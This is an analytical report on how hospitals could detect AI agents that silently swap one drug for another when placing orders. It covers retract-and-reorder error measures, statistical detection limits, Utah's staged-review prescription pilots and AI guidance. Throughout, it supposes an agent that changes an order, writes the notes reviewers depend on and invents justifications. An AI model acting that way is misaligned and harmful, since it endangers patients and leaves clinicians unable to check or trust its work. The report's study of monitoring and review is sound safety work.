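Cases of medicine tampering show the value of outside evidence. In 2012, Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire found a cluster of hepatitis C infections among patients of its cardiac unit. Investigators traced the infections to a technician who had been stealing syringes of the opioid fentanyl and replacing them with syringes of saline. The technician pleaded guilty in 2013. The infections exposed the thefts, and genetic testing of the virus linked the patients' cases.

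Stock records exposed a different case in Kansas City, where a retail pharmacist supplied diluted chemotherapy to doctors' offices. In 2001, a drug company's sales representative noticed that the pharmacist was selling more of one cancer drug than the pharmacy had bought. A doctor then had a sample tested, and it contained far less of the drug than it should have. The pharmacist pleaded guilty the following year.

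In both cases, the evidence came from sources that the person responsible did not control. The comparison with agents is limited, however. A diverter leaves the order correct and changes the drug, so stock counts and syringe tests can reveal the mismatch. If an agent changed the order instead, a cabinet count of rivaroxaban would match the number of doses given. Bleeding would also be less likely than a cluster of hepatitis C to prompt an investigation.

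### Measuring swaps afterwards

Clinicians sometimes notice a wrong order soon after signing it, cancel it and enter the right one. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to count these events from the record's activity log. The method is called retract-and-reorder, and the paper's senior author, Jason Adelman, helped develop it. The best-known version counts an order as a likely wrong-patient error if a clinician cancels it within 10 minutes and enters it for another patient within the next 10.

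At a large US health system, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within half an hour. Two-thirds of the cancelled orders were for medicines. To find out how many such events are real errors, researchers phone the clinician within six hours to ask what happened. In a version of this method that detects changes of frequency, 130 of 151 events (86%) were errors. A related method counts orders that staff mark as mistakes, and *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* reports that about 70% of those are true errors.

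A clinician who signed the rivaroxaban draft, spotted the name ten minutes later and ordered apixaban would produce the right sequence. But a hospital would have to change the method in several ways to find swaps made by agents:

- The search excludes orders that computers generate, so it could drop an agent's orders altogether.
- The same clinician has to cancel and re-enter the order. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the method to cases in which a colleague cancels it.
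- Reviewers treat a change between two suitable drugs as a false positive. The interviewer would need to ask whether the first drug was the one the clinician had chosen.

Even then, the method counts only errors that someone caught. Hospitals could get an earlier signal by also counting how often clinicians change the drug name in a draft before signing it.

The method is more useful for testing redesigns, because it produces enough events for very large trials. One trial covered 12.1 million orders by 3,356 clinicians and compared a limit of one open patient record with a limit of four. The one-record limit, which federal guidance had recommended on the basis of expert opinion, did not reduce wrong-patient orders. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a children's hospital system, a photograph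 of the patient in the record was associated with 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event. A hospital could similarly randomise clinicians to work with or without a warning that compares orders with stored decisions.

#### Shifts in drug choice

Swaps that nobody reverses may still change how often a hospital uses each drug. Suppose a hospital writes 500 anticoagulant orders a month, 70% of them for apixaban. The monthly count of apixaban orders would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 (√(500 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 10.2).

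An agent that replaced 10% of the apixaban with rivaroxaban would lower the count by 35, which would be noticeable in the first month. If it replaced 1%, the count would fall by 3.5, and the hospital would need about five and a half years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Shortages, new guidelines and new staff also change drug choice over such periods. This check can therefore detect an agent that often substitutes one drug for another, but not one that does so occasionally.

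### Autonomy in stages

Hospitals could require an agent to perform well under close review before it acts alone. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals for outpatients. The state has set aside some licensing rules so that Doctronic, an AI service, can renew about 190 medicines for patients who already have a prescription. Doctronic cannot start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances.

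The agreement sets out three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it is sent. The company then reviews 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Other accounts differ. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) report that the first 250 reviews are required for each group of drugs, which is much stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases.

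The pilot has progressed slowly and was still in its first stage after seven months. Between January and September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. If the 250 reviews apply to each drug group, 2,317 requests would be enough to finish that stage for nine groups at most.

#### What the agreement rates measure

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the system. Physicians thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Later data included 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the system.

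The 97% figure is generous because the system gets a second chance whenever the first physician objects. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have agreed with it because it had recorded a patient's answer wrongly. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", and that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

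Utah considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed the benefits against the information prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a drug (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). This comparison is fair for renewals, because a busy clinic may also approve them with little review.

#### Objections in Utah

Physicians have objected to the pilot from the start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first stage. Alan Smith, who heads the board, told the Associated Press that the pilot's drug list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.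 Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staging itself because human review becomes occasional after the early cases. That criticism would also apply to hospitals. An agent's behaviour can change when its developer updates the model, so a hospital that relaxed its reviews after 250 good orders would need to restart them after each update.

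About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

#### Lessons for hospital orders

The pilot is a poor test of silent substitution because a renewal can be checked against the earlier prescription. If the system renewed rivaroxaban for a patient who takes apixaban, the order would conflict with the label on the pill bottle and the pharmacy network's records. A new decision on a hospital ward has no earlier prescription to check it against.

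Hospitals can learn more from how Utah sets its thresholds. A second pilot, run by the company Legion, covers psychiatric prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement on first review would not have met either threshold.

Even with a clear threshold, a system can pass by chance. One that barely passed Legion's first stage, with 246 agreements in 250, could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 96% to 99.4%. To detect silent substitution, the staged reviews would also have to include a comparison of each order with the clinician's decision.

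Utah's other pilots also start with narrow tasks. One lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It uses a fixed list of skin treatments and excludes oral drugs (Mesko, 2026, *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*). The hospital systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). A hospital could similarly start with drugs such as laxatives and leave anticoagulants until last.

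### What current guidance covers

Federal rules and guidance on signatures and pharmacist review already keep agents from placing routine hospital orders alone, but they do not require anyone to compare the order with the decision behind it.

Guidance specific to AI is more general. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance asking hospitals to govern their AI tools, monitor them after installation and report safety events confidentially. ASHP, the US society of hospital pharmacists, said in a 2020 statement that pharmacists should help choose, test and oversee AI that affects medicines. A hospital could follow both documents and still let an agent write the order and the notes.

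Federal regulators have mostly left oversight of AI agents that prescribe medication to the states. The Food and Drug Administration told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Perrone reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach. A 2016 federal law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That condition would protect patients more if the basis had to be something the software had not written, because an invented preference for one tablet a day also looks like a reason a professional could review.

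The American Medical Association criticized the Utah pilot, warning that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". The Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports licensing AI medical services, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest, but their concern about patients' changing health is valid regardless.

### Additions with weak support

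The evidence on nurses' double checks and second AI models gives little support for adding another check of the same kind if it relies on the same agent-written note, though adding one is the easiest response to a new risk.

More elaborate panels of models have the same weakness. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system in which AI agents play nurse, physician and specialist, and pass difficult cases up to the next tier. It beat other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. On medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the next best method.

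Those are real gains on cases that need medical judgement. But every tier works from the same description of the case, so if that description omits a decision about apixaban, adding tiers would not recover it. In a separate test by Kim and colleagues, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, a larger improvement that came from adding people who could contribute something new. No hospital has reported a trial of the system.

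### Delay, warnings and staff time

The redesigns differ in how much they would delay treatment, which clinicians may reasonably worry about. Comparing two codes takes no staff time when they match, and for urgent drugs the hospital could give the dose first and compare the codes afterwards. Asking for an indication need not slow prescribers, as participants in the trial by Feather and colleagues finished their orders faster with the tool. Full reconciliation takes 24 minutes or more per patient, so hospitals would have to reserve extra rounds of it for patients on high-risk drugs.

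False warnings are a more serious problem. If an agent silently changed one order in 1,000 and the comparison performed as well as it did in the mail-order pharmacy, a hospital with 6,600 orders a day would get about 14 warnings a day, half of them real. Speech recognition would probably cause more false warnings. If they occurred on 1% of orders, clinicians would see 66 a day, and about one warning in eleven would be real.

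Permitted swaps would add to these numbers unless the software could recognise them. The hospital would need to give the software a list of approved swaps and require a record of each swap made. Pharmacists would have to maintain the list, and an agent must not be able to edit it.

### If agents make fewer errors than people

The best argument against delay is that agents might already be safer than the people they assist. Prescribers make errors in about 7% of prescriptions, and an agent doesn't get tired or forget an allergy on the screen. In the Utah agreement, Doctronic cites a study of 500 telehealth visits in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The result suggests the system makes sensible choices, but it doesn't show whether an agent carries out a choice that someone else made.

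Suppose existing checks catch half of ordinary prescribing errors but never catch an agent silently swapping one drug for another. With people writing the orders, 3.5% of prescriptions would reach patients with an error. An agent that halved the ordinary errors but silently swapped the drug in 0.1% of orders would reduce that share to 1.85%. If the errors were equally serious, refusing to use the agent would harm more patients than using it.

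In this example, the agent would do worse than people only if it swapped more than 1.75% of orders. The numbers are invented, and a hospital can't tell whether its own agent exceeds that rate without counting the swaps. It could count them by running the comparison with stored decisions silently at first, on a few high-risk drugs, while clinicians kept signing every order.
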